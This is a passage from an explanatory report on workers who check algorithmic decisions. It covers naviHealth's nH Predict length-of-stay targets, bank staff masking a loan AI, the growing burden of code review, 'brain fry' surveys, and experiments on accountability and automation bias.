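| Clerk overrides | 10 errors | 2 correct decisions |

Only two of the 12 overrides are right. Total errors rise from four without the clerk to 12 with the clerk.

Naito's formula for the errors that get through needs an extra term to cover this:

V × [p × (1 − d) + (1 − p) × f]

As before, V is the number of cases, p is the system's error rate and d is the share of errors caught. The share of correct decisions that the checker wrongly reverses is f. Without a checker, there are V × p errors, and a checker reduces that number only if p × d is greater than (1 − p) × f. For the clerk, f has to be below about 1%. If it were 5%, the clerk would add ten errors, so even catching all four of the software's errors wouldn't be enough.

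The same clerk would be useful with worse software. If the software got 40 of the 200 cases wrong, the clerk would correct 20 of those errors and wrongly reverse eight of the 160 correct decisions, cutting the total from 40 errors to 28. So as the software improves, a clerk whose performance stays the same can go from reducing the total number of errors to increasing it.

The 5% figure is invented, and the calculation counts every error equally. If the clerk reversed only refusals, two people would get payments they had been wrongly refused, and the ten new errors would be payments to people who weren't entitled to them. Some people would accept that exchange, but the office's auditors might not.

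Overriding is risky for the clerk, because a manager who reviews the 12 overrides will find ten errors, all made by the clerk. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) argue that a recommendation can act as a default that people are reluctant to depart from, for example when a doctor fears the consequences of deviating from a recommended procedure.

Agreeing with an algorithm can seem safer than overruling it. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compares bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive an algorithm's recommendation. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient made lenient decisions 30–40% more common. Albright suggests that the recommendation may have reduced the judges' liability for mistakes. This explanation is consistent with the finding that the mock jurors judged doctors more kindly for following an AI's advice.

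Agreeing isn't safe either. When the clerk signs, the decision is right 186 times out of 188, but the other two are errors the clerk is there to catch. If a claimant complains, the payslip that proves the mistake may have been in the file all along. At the time, though, 12 other files looked wrong, and the clerk couldn't tell which two of them really were. Signing everything would cut the day's errors from 12 to four, but the clerk would have to explain why all four went out with no sign that anyone had checked them.

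## What happens to workers who disagree with the system?

An employer can discourage workers from disagreeing with a system without forbidding it. The best documented case is naviHealth, which American health insurers hire to manage how long they pay for a patient's nursing home care after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, bought the company in 2020 and renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The patients belong to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run with public money as an alternative to Medicare, the government's insurance for older and disabled people.

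Most of the public evidence comes from Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT, whose 2023 articles appear on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. They drew on internal documents and interviews with former employees, nearly all of them anonymous. UnitedHealth denies their central claim, that a computer's prediction determined who got care.

### What nH Predict took in and produced

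The tool is called nH Predict. A case manager, usually a nurse or therapist, entered a patient's diagnosis and other medical problems, then answered questions about daily life, such as how much trouble the patient had eating with a spoon. The tool also used the patient's age and living situation. It searched a database of six million past patients for similar people and, within minutes, produced an estimated length of stay, a target discharge date and a forecast of the care the patient would need.

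The estimate for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, was 16.6 days. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. According to her medical notes, she couldn't dress herself or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative".

An estimate like this reflects how long earlier patients stayed, which may not be how long they needed to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies algorithmic bias, told Ross and Herman that some people leave nursing homes because they can't pay or have poor insurance, and the tool learns from those stays too.

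### Who could say yes, and who could say no

UnitedHealth Group says in a court filing, *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), that its case managers, whom it calls care coordinators, may approve more care but may not refuse it. Only medical directors, who are physicians, may refuse care, and care coordinators refer cases to them when they can't tell whether a patient still qualifies. The company has about 2,000 care coordinators and 122 medical directors.

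Officially, it is easier to give a patient more time than to refuse it, because only a refusal needs a second person. But former case managers said that in practice they had to request extensions, and that these requests were usually denied.

The tool also influenced when coordinators reviewed a patient's case. UnitedHealth says coordinators use it to help set review dates but can choose other dates. According to Ross and Herman, naviHealth told coordinators to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the exact day the tool had predicted.

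Until November 2023, naviHealth staff who handled rehabilitation requests couldn't approve most of those from permanent nursing home residents themselves and had to send them to a physician. One current and one former employee said the physicians almost always refused. NaviHealth rejected that description and said these cases were complex enough to need a physician, but it also said it didn't know its denial rates. When managers lifted the restrictions, the current employee was baffled and said, "You tied our hands so tight".

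### From 3% to 1%

Internal documents show that in 2022 naviHealth set case managers a target of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the predicted days, and in 2023 it narrowed this to less than 1%. The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group, so if the tool predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, their stays could total 101.

The 1% target leaves very little room for extra days. One case manager had 27 patients, and the tool had just estimated 17 days for one of them. If all 27 had the same estimate, they would have 459 days in total, and the target would allow fewer than five extra days for the whole group, which a single patient who caught pneumonia could use up.

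A case manager could also miss the target through bad luck. Suppose the estimates are right on average, but individual stays vary with a standard deviation of eight days (a guess). A case manager with 27 patients at a time will see about 580 in a year. Even if every patient stays exactly as long as necessary, their total days will exceed the estimate by more than 3% in about 6% of years, and by more than 1% in about 30%. If the patients are sicker than the tool assumes, the case manager will miss the target more often.

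The 2023 target also counted short stays, including those of patients who soon went back to hospital. A patient predicted to stay 17 days who returned to hospital on day five would therefore free up 12 days for the case manager's other patients.

A naviHealth spokesperson told Ross and Herman that the target was based on company-wide data and was one of several measures of performance. The spokesperson said that missing it led supervisors to look more closely at the reasons, and that they didn't judge anyone on it alone. A 1% target makes more sense for a whole company than for one employee, since most of the random variation averages out over so many patients. But the figure also appeared in a case manager's written goals for 2023, and a presentation to staff showed how employees did against it month by month.

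### Amber Lynch's dismissal

The documents show that the target existed, but the evidence about what happened to people who missed it comes mostly from former employees, who said they risked discipline and possibly dismissal. Managers resisted when staff tried to keep patients beyond the predicted date, and asked whether those who tried repeatedly needed retraining.

Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist in Georgia, was the only former employee to give her name. NaviHealth put her on a performance plan and fired her in the spring of 2023. She said the company fired her for missing her goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing paperwork late, which she blamed on her caseload. Her dismissal therefore doesn't show that missing the target alone was enough to get someone fired.

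Lynch recalled a 78-year-old man recovering from knee surgery who still couldn't manage the stairs in his home when his predicted discharge date arrived. A manager told her to ask the nursing home whether it had taught him to go up and down the stairs on his bottom. The nursing home's director of rehabilitation said he wasn't safe on the stairs and refused to have him try. Lynch felt terrible about asking, but she also thought Medicare's rules probably didn't support a longer stay, so her complaint in this case was as much about the rules as about the tool.

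Following the prediction could also cause trouble for workers. Patients could appeal when naviHealth stopped paying, and an appeal typically added several days to a stay. Lynch said her supervisor told her that her patients appealed too often and asked whether she was finding out why. She risked missing her target if she pressed for more time, but if she didn't, the patient might appeal, which also counted against her.

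Documenting a case well didn't always keep a worker's recommendation from being overturned. In 2021, naviHealth employees complained in internal messages that a physician kept overturning their recommendations for longer stays. In two cases they mentioned, the patients still needed intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare classes as skilled care. A supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing" and told them to keep documenting their cases. A naviHealth manager said the company was unaware of the complaints and trained its physicians to read every document.

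### The company's reply and the lawsuits

UnitedHealth has said since 2023 that nH Predict is a guide for planning a patient's care and does not decide coverage. In its 2026 filing, which cites declarations by its own staff, the company adds that physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient "without relying on nH Predict". Frances Walter's records are hard to reconcile with this claim, because a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6 days while arguing that she no longer qualified. But that was in 2019, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, and Walter had a different insurer.

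Patients and their families sued in November 2023. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that naviHealth disciplines and dismisses employees who deviate from the prediction, whatever the patient needs. The complaint relies on STAT's reporting for this allegation, so it doesn't independently confirm what the former employees said.

The complaint is also the source of the widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. That figure is the share of appealed refusals that the company or a judge reversed, according to STAT's *UnitedHealth faces class action lawsuit over algorithmic care denials in Medicare Advantage* (2023). It doesn't measure the tool's error rate, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and a reversal shows that the company's decision was wrong, not necessarily the tool's prediction. The complaint's claim that only 0.2% of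 patients appeal is even weaker, because its footnote cites a study of a different kind of insurance. In Medicare Advantage, patients appealed about 12% of refused requests for advance approval in 2023, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded, according to Potter's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026).

In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two surviving contract claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept a promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026, an order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (*Order*, 2026) required the company to hand over its care coordinators' performance evaluations and their pay and disciplinary records, going back to November 2017. These could show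 whether Lynch's experience was typical. The court postponed the question of whether nH Predict decided coverage.

The wait may be long. Under the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent everyone affected, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Humana, another insurer that used the tool, faces a similar suit in Kentucky, which a judge allowed to proceed in August 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge’s Go-Ahead*, 2025). Humana has until 13 January 2027 to respond on whether that case can be a class action (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky, *Order*, 2026).

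*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that UnitedHealth refused 8.7% of requests for post-hospital care in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022, according to Healthcare Dive. The rise coincided with the company's use of nH Predict, but that doesn't prove the tool caused it. These were requests for approval before care began, whereas the 1% target concerned patients already in a nursing home.

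So far, the case managers haven't served as much of a moral shield. The lawsuits and news coverage blame the insurers and the algorithm, and the plaintiffs didn't sue any employees by name. But UnitedHealth's legal defence is that its physicians, not the tool, refused the care. Case managers with a length-of-stay target put together the files those physicians work from.

### Free to disagree, at a price

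NaviHealth's case managers could always ask for more days than the system predicted, but doing so meant extra work, questions from a supervisor and worse figures at the end of the month. Since accepting the prediction required no explanation, NaviHealth didn't need to forbid these requests to discourage them.

One of NaviHealth's training documents put the burden of proof on whoever disagreed with the tool. If a nurse said a patient wasn't safe to leave, the case manager was to reply that the tool had compared the patient with similar people across the country. The document suggested asking, "Why would this patient be any different?" NaviHealth said this was meant to draw out evidence from nursing homes. The question is fair, and a good nurse may have an answer, but nobody had to explain why the patient was like the others.

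Disagreeing with the system can take a lot of a worker's time even without a target. The hypothetical benefits clerk has 2.4 minutes for each of 200 claims and overrides the software 12 times a day. If the office required a written reason for every override, and each took 12 minutes to write, the clerk would spend almost two and a half hours a day on them, enough time to sign 60 claims. The clerk would still be allowed to override the software, but would have to stay late to do it.

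A rule like this also favours overrides that are easy to document, such as one based on a payslip that contradicts the software. A therapist's sense that a patient will fall at home may be just as accurate, but it is harder to put in writing.

The office also ends up with a record of the clerk's reasons for every override, but none for the claims the clerk signed without overriding the system. If one of those decisions turns out to be wrong, the clerk has no way to show that anyone thought about it.

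Workers in public employment offices can also face pressure not to disagree with the system, even without naviHealth's profit motive. In the Polish offices described earlier, managers feared scrutiny from above, so some discouraged their advisers from overriding the system. Austria's defence of its algorithm as merely a second opinion is reasonable only if advisers can reject that opinion as easily as they can accept it.

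This makes override rates hard to interpret. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode 18% of their algorithm's recommendations, and participants in the Swiss experiment changed 63% of the estimates they were allowed to change. But judges are much harder to discipline than case managers, and the participants risked only a few francs. If either group had needed a supervisor's approval for each change, the rate would probably have been lower, even if their opinions were the same. A low rate can mean that staff trust the system, that they aren't checking its output, or that they have learned that overriding it isn't worth the trouble.

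The Senate investigators worried that medical staff may feel pressured to go along with AI for the sake of efficiency, even where insurers use it only to approve requests, according to Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims*.

### The case for discouraging overrides

Employers have good reasons to limit overrides, including the evidence on their accuracy. Most of those bail judges did worse than the algorithm would have done alone. Ten of the clerk's 12 daily overrides were mistakes, which left 12 wrong decisions a day in total. If having to write reasons cut the overrides to two a day, the total would fall to between two errors (if both overrides were right) and six (if both were wrong). In this example, the paperwork helps claimants even if it makes the clerk miserable.

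NaviHealth's new owner also wanted clinical staff to handle similar cases alike. The company took on many more of them after the sale, and without a common standard, the length of a patient's stay depends partly on which case manager handles the case.

The people arguing for longer stays sometimes had a financial interest too. Ross and Herman write that nursing homes made large profits for decades by prolonging stays, and that some of the care they billed to Medicare was unnecessary or never took place. One former case manager supported using the tool because it aimed to get people home sooner, where most want to be and where they are less likely to catch an infection. Several others found it useful for understanding what a patient was likely to need but objected to how managers used it.

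These arguments justify checking overrides, but not naviHealth's target. A company that wanted consistency would also worry about stays that were too short, but the target penalised only those that were too long. The argument from accuracy also requires evidence that the system is more accurate than the staff. Researchers tested the bail algorithm against what defendants later did, but naviHealth had published no study of how well nH Predict performed in practice. Without one, nobody could tell whether a case manager who kept missing the target was too lenient or had sicker patients.

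If an employer has good evidence that its workers' overrides do harm, it can reasonably tell them to follow the system. But the employer then has much less reason to blame them when the system is wrong.

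## How does the checking role change workload, strain and relations with customers?

Workers have to deal with the people a system turns down, even if they never disagree with it. A banker told Lee and colleagues, who interviewed 16 US workers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me."

### Three roles for the software

Lee and colleagues used university mailing lists and workplace flyers to find people who had worked with a decision system for at least three months. Each interview lasted about an hour and a half and took place at the person's workplace, where they demonstrated the system. The researchers then compared the jobs by asking who made the decision, who could influence it, who had to explain it and who bore the consequences when it went wrong. They found that the software played one of three roles:

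| Role of the software | Workers | What they answered for | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 6 doctors | their own decisions | warnings about when the output might be unreliable, and other possible answers |
| Arbiter | 5 bank staff | the software's decisions, in front of customers | reasons customers could act on, and a way to correct a case |
| Manager | 5 people, from crew members at a chain to a recruiting director | following the software, or justifying a departure from it | a view of how it treated people over time, and somebody to discuss it with |

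The doctors had almost no accountability-authority asymmetry, because they still decided the cases they answered for. "We make the final call," one radiologist said. The third group had some asymmetry, because its members had to explain their decisions only when they departed from the software, much as at naviHealth. One crew member wondered why the scheduling system always put the same colleague at the bar, and missed the conversations with managers and other workers that the system had replaced.

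One bank loan officer had two clients who were friends in very similar circumstances, and the system approved one and refused the other. All he could say was, "Uh, I don't know man, I'm sorry." Two branch managers described customers who had gone bankrupt because of a medical insurance problem or a natural disaster. They thought the system failed to account properly for these circumstances, but it gave them little opportunity to record them or change the result.

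The bank staff needed a better explanation of which factors had led to a refusal and what would have to change for the customer to get a loan. "Which levers do I need to pull?" one banker asked. In a design exercise during the same session, the staff sketched explanations for the customer rather than for themselves. They also needed a way to add missing facts to a case or repair the decision. Only this would give the employee more control, but a good explanation might give the customer some, since a person who knows that a smaller loan would go through can ask for one.

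A sample of sixteen people can show that jobs like this exist, but not how common they are. Each role also came mainly from one line of work, so the doctors and the bankers may have differed because of their professions rather than the software. The researchers heard only from workers in the United States, not from their customers or the people who chose the software. They do cite a 2026 study by Özdemir and colleagues that found something similar among frontline supervisors, who are held accountable for algorithmic outcomes they can neither fully understand nor contest.

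### Hiding the computer from the customer

*‘Let Me Explain’* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025), a much longer field study, shows what can happen in those conversations with customers. It compares a German bank, a biotechnology company that develops plant varieties, and the recruitment staff of a consumer goods firm. Each researcher was already studying one of the three when they noticed that, in every case, software had taken over a decision from experts who couldn't easily overrule the software but still had to explain the result. The fieldwork ranged from two years at the biotechnology company to six at the bank and included about 380 days of observation. The researchers also interviewed the experts and their clients and read company documents.

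The bank handed its loan decisions to an AI tool in 2017. Until then, loan consultants could approve a borderline customer at a higher interest rate, and when they refused someone they took care to explain why, often by pointing to the danger of too much debt. Now they typed in the customer's details and clicked "make a decision". If the tool refused the loan, it produced a page of reasons, but these often made no sense to the consultants. One couldn't see how a person with an above-average income and no debts could have an "unstable financial situation".

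The consultants responded by hiding the tool. They kept the screen turned away from the customer and gave reasons of their own, such as a new income threshold. "How should the customer know?" one of them said. Mayer and colleagues call this *masking*. The consultants did it largely because they feared for their jobs, since a customer who realised that the consultant was only entering data might as well apply online.

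Customers didn't find these explanations very convincing. In one meeting the researchers observed, a consultant blamed the customer's credit history. The customer said he had no outstanding debts, and the consultant insisted there must be an entry he didn't know about. If there wasn't one, the customer left with a false idea of what he needed to fix. But customers rarely argued, since they assumed the consultant knew best, and some planned to try another bank. Most applied for a loan only once every few years, so the consultants seldom learned that their explanations had failed. The consultants were still masking in 2025, and by then the bank's managers had begun to worry that customers would see no reason to visit a branch.

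The workers in this case helped to make themselves the moral shield. The bank required them to present the tool's decisions, but hiding the tool was their own idea. A consultant who presents a refusal as expert judgement, instead of blaming the computer, invites the customer to blame the consultant rather than the managers who bought the tool. The case doesn't fully fit the account of deployers pushing blame onto unwilling staff, because these consultants would rather answer for a decision they hadn't made than seem unnecessary.

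### The seed sorters did better

The biotechnology company's seed sorters had also lost their main decision to a machine. They used to judge seeds by sight and touch, drawing on decades of experience, and supply chain managers relied on their advice to decide which buyers should get which batch. The new machines evaluated and sorted the seeds in one step, so nobody could overturn the result. The sorters loaded the seeds, cleaned the floor and explained the outcome.

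At first the sorters masked too. When a manager asked why a batch had done badly, they would mention colour or size, whether or not the machine had used either. "You feel a bit stupid," one sorter said of not knowing the real answer. But the sorters dealt with the same managers repeatedly, and one manager complained in a team meeting that "colour" wasn't enough to plan where to send the seed. So the sorters studied the machine's images and worked out what the patterns might mean, such as seeds that would come up late. They began meeting the managers weekly, and later taught them to read the images themselves.

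The sorters ended up with at least as much authority over the managers as before, although they did not regain the power to change how a machine sorted a batch. This is good evidence that answering for a machine's decisions need not damage a worker's position. But this outcome depended on time, regular contact with the same people, and a product they could inspect. The managers' approval also doesn't prove that the explanations were right. Some managers used the explanations to tell unhappy buyers that they had mishandled the seed and wouldn't get a refund.

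The recruiters had less to lose, because senior managers had never thought much of their judgement. The managers also complained when a candidate interviewed badly, which mattered because the firm assessed recruiters partly on how many of their candidates passed interviews. When an AI tool took over the screening in 2018, the recruiters lost control over the decision but could now point to something other than their own judgement. They showed the managers the tool's scores and graphs, hoping that data would persuade people who had ignored their opinions.

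Mayer and colleagues think the differences depended on whether clients already valued the experts' knowledge and whether the experts met the same clients often enough to learn what those clients needed. Three organisations are too few to separate these two conditions from the other differences between a bank, a seed company and a recruitment department. But the second condition is worrying for staff who handle loans or benefits, because they usually meet each person only once.

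When software speeds up the work, more people also call to ask about their decisions. Suppose the hypothetical benefits clerk, who used to decide 20 claims a day and now signs 200, works in an office that refuses 30% of claims. If one refused claimant in ten calls to ask why, and each call takes six minutes, the clerk goes from about three such calls a week to six a day. Those six calls take 36 minutes, enough time to sign 15 claims. The clerk will also have spent only 2.4 minutes on each caller's file, down from 24.

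### Three times as much code

The weakest step in the five-step argument was the claim that automation brings each worker more cases. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for it from a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set its engineers a target of doubling their output with AI within a year, measured by the number of pull requests. These are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they become part of the product.

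The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end, each active developer was submitting about twice as many as in early 2025, and the company's total had grown 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

The reviewers didn't do twice as much careful reviewing, however. The share of pull requests on which a person left a written comment fell from about 39% to 21%, and the share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. Here is roughly what those percentages mean for every 100 pull requests the company used to handle:

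| What people did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it without comment | 50 | 145 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

As the number of reviewers grew by 50%, the median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention for real reviewing and simply approved the rest. A silent approval may follow a close reading that found nothing wrong, but it puts the reviewer's name on the code without showing what they checked.

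When checking became a bottleneck, the company mostly coped by shifting part of the work from people to other software. AI review tools covered about 19% of pull requests at the start of the study and 84% at the end, and late in the study the company began approving some changes automatically. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which suggests that reducing human review did no obvious harm, at least in the short term, but He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many kinds of defects.

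Developers seem to have worked slightly longer hours. They were active on about one more day a month, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. But these figures cover writing code as well as reviewing it, and the researchers didn't ask anyone how tired they were or who was blamed for bugs. The company was unusually keen on AI and didn't limit spending on it, so the rise in volume is probably near the top of what other firms can expect.

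Public code shows a milder version of the same trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, and this rate held steady throughout. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. Review fell most steeply for changes by "fleet operators", apparently people who run many AI agents at once. Other people reviewed about half of these changes in early 2024, but that share later fell below 30%. The loss of human review may therefore be concentrated among a few very productive people rather than spread across everyone who uses AI.

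In a survey of people who review code, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), respondents reported more pressure from the number of submissions, and 26% said that low-effort AI-generated changes from newcomers were a major problem. Interviews for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that rising volume leads some reviewers to use AI for reviewing too. They then have less to read but must check the AI's comments, and 89% of developers in that study said they check whether such comments are valid.

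### Brain fry

None of this shows that the reviewers found the work harder to bear. The best-known figures on fatigue come from the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which advises companies on adopting AI. For *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (*Harvard Business Review*, March 2026), Bedard, Kropp and colleagues surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies.

Of those who used AI, 14% said they had experienced "brain fry". According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), the survey asked whether people had *ever* had mental fatigue from using, interacting with or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity, so a single episode would count. Respondents also had to judge for themselves whether AI, rather than a deadline or a poor night's sleep, had caused their fatigue.

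*'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight put in 14% more mental effort and had 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Reading and interpreting text from a language model counted as high oversight, while letting an agent complete administrative tasks did not.

People with brain fry also reported more mistakes, including serious ones, and 34% of them intended to leave their employer, compared with 25% of the others. These are all self-reports from one survey, so they can't show cause. Jobs that involve a lot of oversight may have been more demanding before AI arrived. People who are already exhausted may also find any extra checking harder. BCG's commercial interest could bias the findings in either direction, since a consultancy gains both from enthusiasm about AI and from problems that companies might pay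 it to solve.

The Decoder reports that 26% of AI users in marketing had experienced "brain fry", but only 6% in legal departments. This doesn't fit neatly with the idea that responsibility is what wears people out, because lawyers might be expected to worry more than marketers about signing off an AI's mistake. Lawyers may use fewer tools or be more used to close reading, but the percentages alone don't show whether either explains the difference.

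The survey also found lower burnout among people who used AI to spend less time on routine, repetitive tasks, according to Help Net Security's *More AI tools, more burnout! New research explains why*. Burnout is a chronic condition of exhaustion and negative feelings about work, whereas brain fry is an acute overload of attention and memory. ITPro notes that handing over routine tasks was not necessarily associated with less mental fatigue. So a system might relieve a worker of dull tasks and still leave them tired from checking its output. Brain fry was less common where managers provided training and support.

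A study by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, gives some independent support. Rogelberg reports that they followed a US technology firm with 200 employees for eight months and found that AI increased people's workload, which led to more burnout. Employees took in more information and had a weaker boundary between work and the rest of their lives. But the study covered AI use in general, so it doesn't show how much of the strain came from checking.

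### Demands and discretion

Psychologists had a theory about jobs like the clerk's long before AI. In 1979 the American sociologist Robert Karasek proposed what is now known as the job demands-control model. *Demands* are how much a job requires of someone and how fast. *Control*, which Karasek also called decision latitude, is how much say workers have over what they do and how much they can use their skills. He combined the two to get four kinds of job:

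| | Little control | A lot of control |
|---|---|---|
| **Low demands** | passive | low-strain |
| **High demands** | high-strain | active |

The model predicts the most strain in high-strain jobs. People in active jobs work just as hard but can decide how to meet the demands, so they are more likely to learn. People in passive jobs risk losing their skills and initiative. In the weaker version of the prediction, high demands and low control each add to strain. In the stronger version, control also reduces the harm that demands do. Later research has generally supported the weaker version better.

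The clerk's new job looks like a textbook case of high strain, with ten times as many decisions and less say in each. Real checkers' jobs are harder to classify. The German loan consultants had lost most of their control, but nothing suggests that demands on them rose. They feared having nothing to do except type, which sounds more like a passive job. The doctors whom Lee and colleagues interviewed had demanding work and kept the final decision, so their jobs were probably active. The seed sorters arguably moved from a skilled job to a passive one, then made it active again by learning to interpret the machine.

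The software reviewers faced higher demands, but they also had an important kind of control, because they could approve a change without writing anything. That may have protected them from strain but weakened the checking. Having to comment on every change would have made their year much harder.

The BCG results fit the weaker version of the model better than the stronger one. Bedard told Axios that brain fry was affecting people whom others saw as high performers, and the workers most at risk included early adopters and people running several agents. These workers probably have more discretion than a bank employee with a fixed screen. If so, control didn't fully protect them, because they still reported fatigue. But this is a guess about their jobs, since the published findings don't compare workers by how much discretion they have.

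A proper test would need to measure demands, control and strain in the same people, and these studies each cover only part of that:

| Study | Demands | Control | Strain | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | not measured | described in interviews | not measured | described in interviews |
| Mayer and colleagues | not measured | observed | fears about jobs, not measured | observed |
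| Bedard and colleagues | self-rated oversight | not reported | self-rated | not reported |
| He and colleagues | volume of reviews | not measured | not measured | not measured |

The last column is a problem for the claim that responsibility itself adds to the burden. Two studies deal with accountability and the survey measures strain, but none of the three covers both. Karasek's model has no separate category for having to answer for an outcome, though this could count as one more demand, particularly if it means facing angry customers. To test that, a study would have to compare workers with similar caseloads and discretion, only some of whom answer for the system's mistakes. Without that comparison, checking may be tiring just because there is a lot of it, and the responsibility may make no difference.

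### Could it cause moral injury?

Some writers suspect a deeper harm called moral injury, which is lasting psychological damage from doing, failing to prevent or witnessing something that violates a person's own moral beliefs. Clinicians developed the idea mainly through work with war veterans, and Devitt (2022) applies it to people who work with military AI.

Militaries tend to blame needless civilian deaths on a few "bad apples" who meant to kill, or "mad apples" who had lost their judgement. Devitt adds the "cooked" apple, a good soldier whom the military puts in an impossible position. If the system has already selected a target and the operator has neither the time nor the information to question it, the operator can take part in a wrongful killing with little choice. Devitt expects such operators to become moral crumple zones as well. Devitt also thinks AI could help soldiers protect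 civilians, so the argument is about how militaries use it.

This is a hypothesis, and Devitt supports it with argument rather than data on operators' health. Bank work is also very different from combat, because a loan refusal can do real damage but the consultant who explains it hasn't killed anyone. *Moral distress* might describe most checkers' experience better. Nursing ethicists use the term for what people feel when they know what they ought to do but their institution makes it very hard. The branch managers whose customers had gone bankrupt after a disaster seem to have been in that position, and so was Amber Lynch when her manager had her ask about the man and his stairs, though a few uncomfortable episodes like these don't amount to an injury.

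MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* also describes a growing body of research in which AI weakens users' sense of responsibility for the consequences of their decisions. The drone-crash experiment by Faas and colleagues suggests the same. If checkers generally feel less responsible, they should rarely feel guilty about the system's mistakes. That would be good for their peace of mind, but perhaps not for the people affected by their decisions.

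People may also protect themselves by not looking too closely. For a Harvard Business School working paper, Alex Chan had participants act as loan officers and decide on real $10,000 loans using an AI's predictions of who would default. *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026) reports his main finding, that people avoid examining the AI's reasoning if it would cause them moral discomfort. This is one reason to doubt that the checking role causes moral injury, because someone who never learns why the system refused a loan has less to feel guilty about. But people wouldn't avoid the explanation if they were indifferent to it. Avoidance is also much easier in an experiment than at a branch, where the customer is across the desk and wants to know the reason.

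Devitt's list of risks includes both operators who become detached and operators who feel too responsible for a system of which they are only a small part. To tell them apart, Devitt proposes adding questions about responsibility to the interviews researchers use to study how experts make difficult decisions, along with a workplace health and safety tool for identifying psychological risks. Employers could adapt both for ordinary offices. A clerk who sleeps badly after signing 200 claims may be afraid of having approved a mistake, or may have had too many claims to sign. An employer would need to know which before deciding what to change.

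## Does holding checkers responsible make them check better?

The best argument for holding a named person responsible for a system's output is that it may make that person more careful. A clerk who checks 200 claims a day has a reason to read all of them if somebody could ask about any one. Moving the responsibility to the managers who bought the software might be fairer to the clerk, but if the clerk then stopped reading closely, more claimants would get wrong decisions.

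Psychologists studied the effects of accountability long before they tested them in people using automation. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) summarises Philip Tetlock's experiments from the 1980s, in which people who expected to justify their judgements thought more thoroughly and self-critically. For instance, they gave less weight to what they had learned first, which would help a checker who sees the software's answer first.

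### Missed alarms and bad advice

In *Automation*, Skitka describes an experiment that shows the problem accountability would have to fix. Eighty students did a simplified flying task in which they steered with a joystick, pressed a button whenever they passed a marker on a map, and watched for gauges that went into the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that told them when and how to respond. These students knew that the aid made mistakes and that the map and gauges never did. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for six others.

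Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.2 for students without it. They also followed 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, although checking the map or gauges would have shown the mistake. Too much faith in the aid doesn't explain these errors, because the students underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. Overall, students still did better with the aid, giving 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 without it.

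In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability would reduce such errors. According to Wilkins, accountable participants missed fewer problems that the automation had failed to flag, and followed its bad advice less often.

This is the most direct evidence for making checkers accountable. Accountability may have worked in the flying task because the right answer was always somewhere on the screen, and the students only needed a reason to look for it. The hypothetical clerk is in the same position when a payslip in the file contradicts the software, but a bank employee who sees only a score has nothing to check it against.

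*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit in a simulated combat task, where 52 students identified targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more mistakes unless they were held accountable. So accountability may matter most when the system is unreliable.

The results for professionals are less clear. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots in simulated airline-style cockpits. Making some of the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they *felt* accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only when they went back over the data, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.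 Perhaps pilots already feel so responsible for an aircraft that an experimenter can't add much. Either way, putting a checker's name on a form may not change how the checker works.

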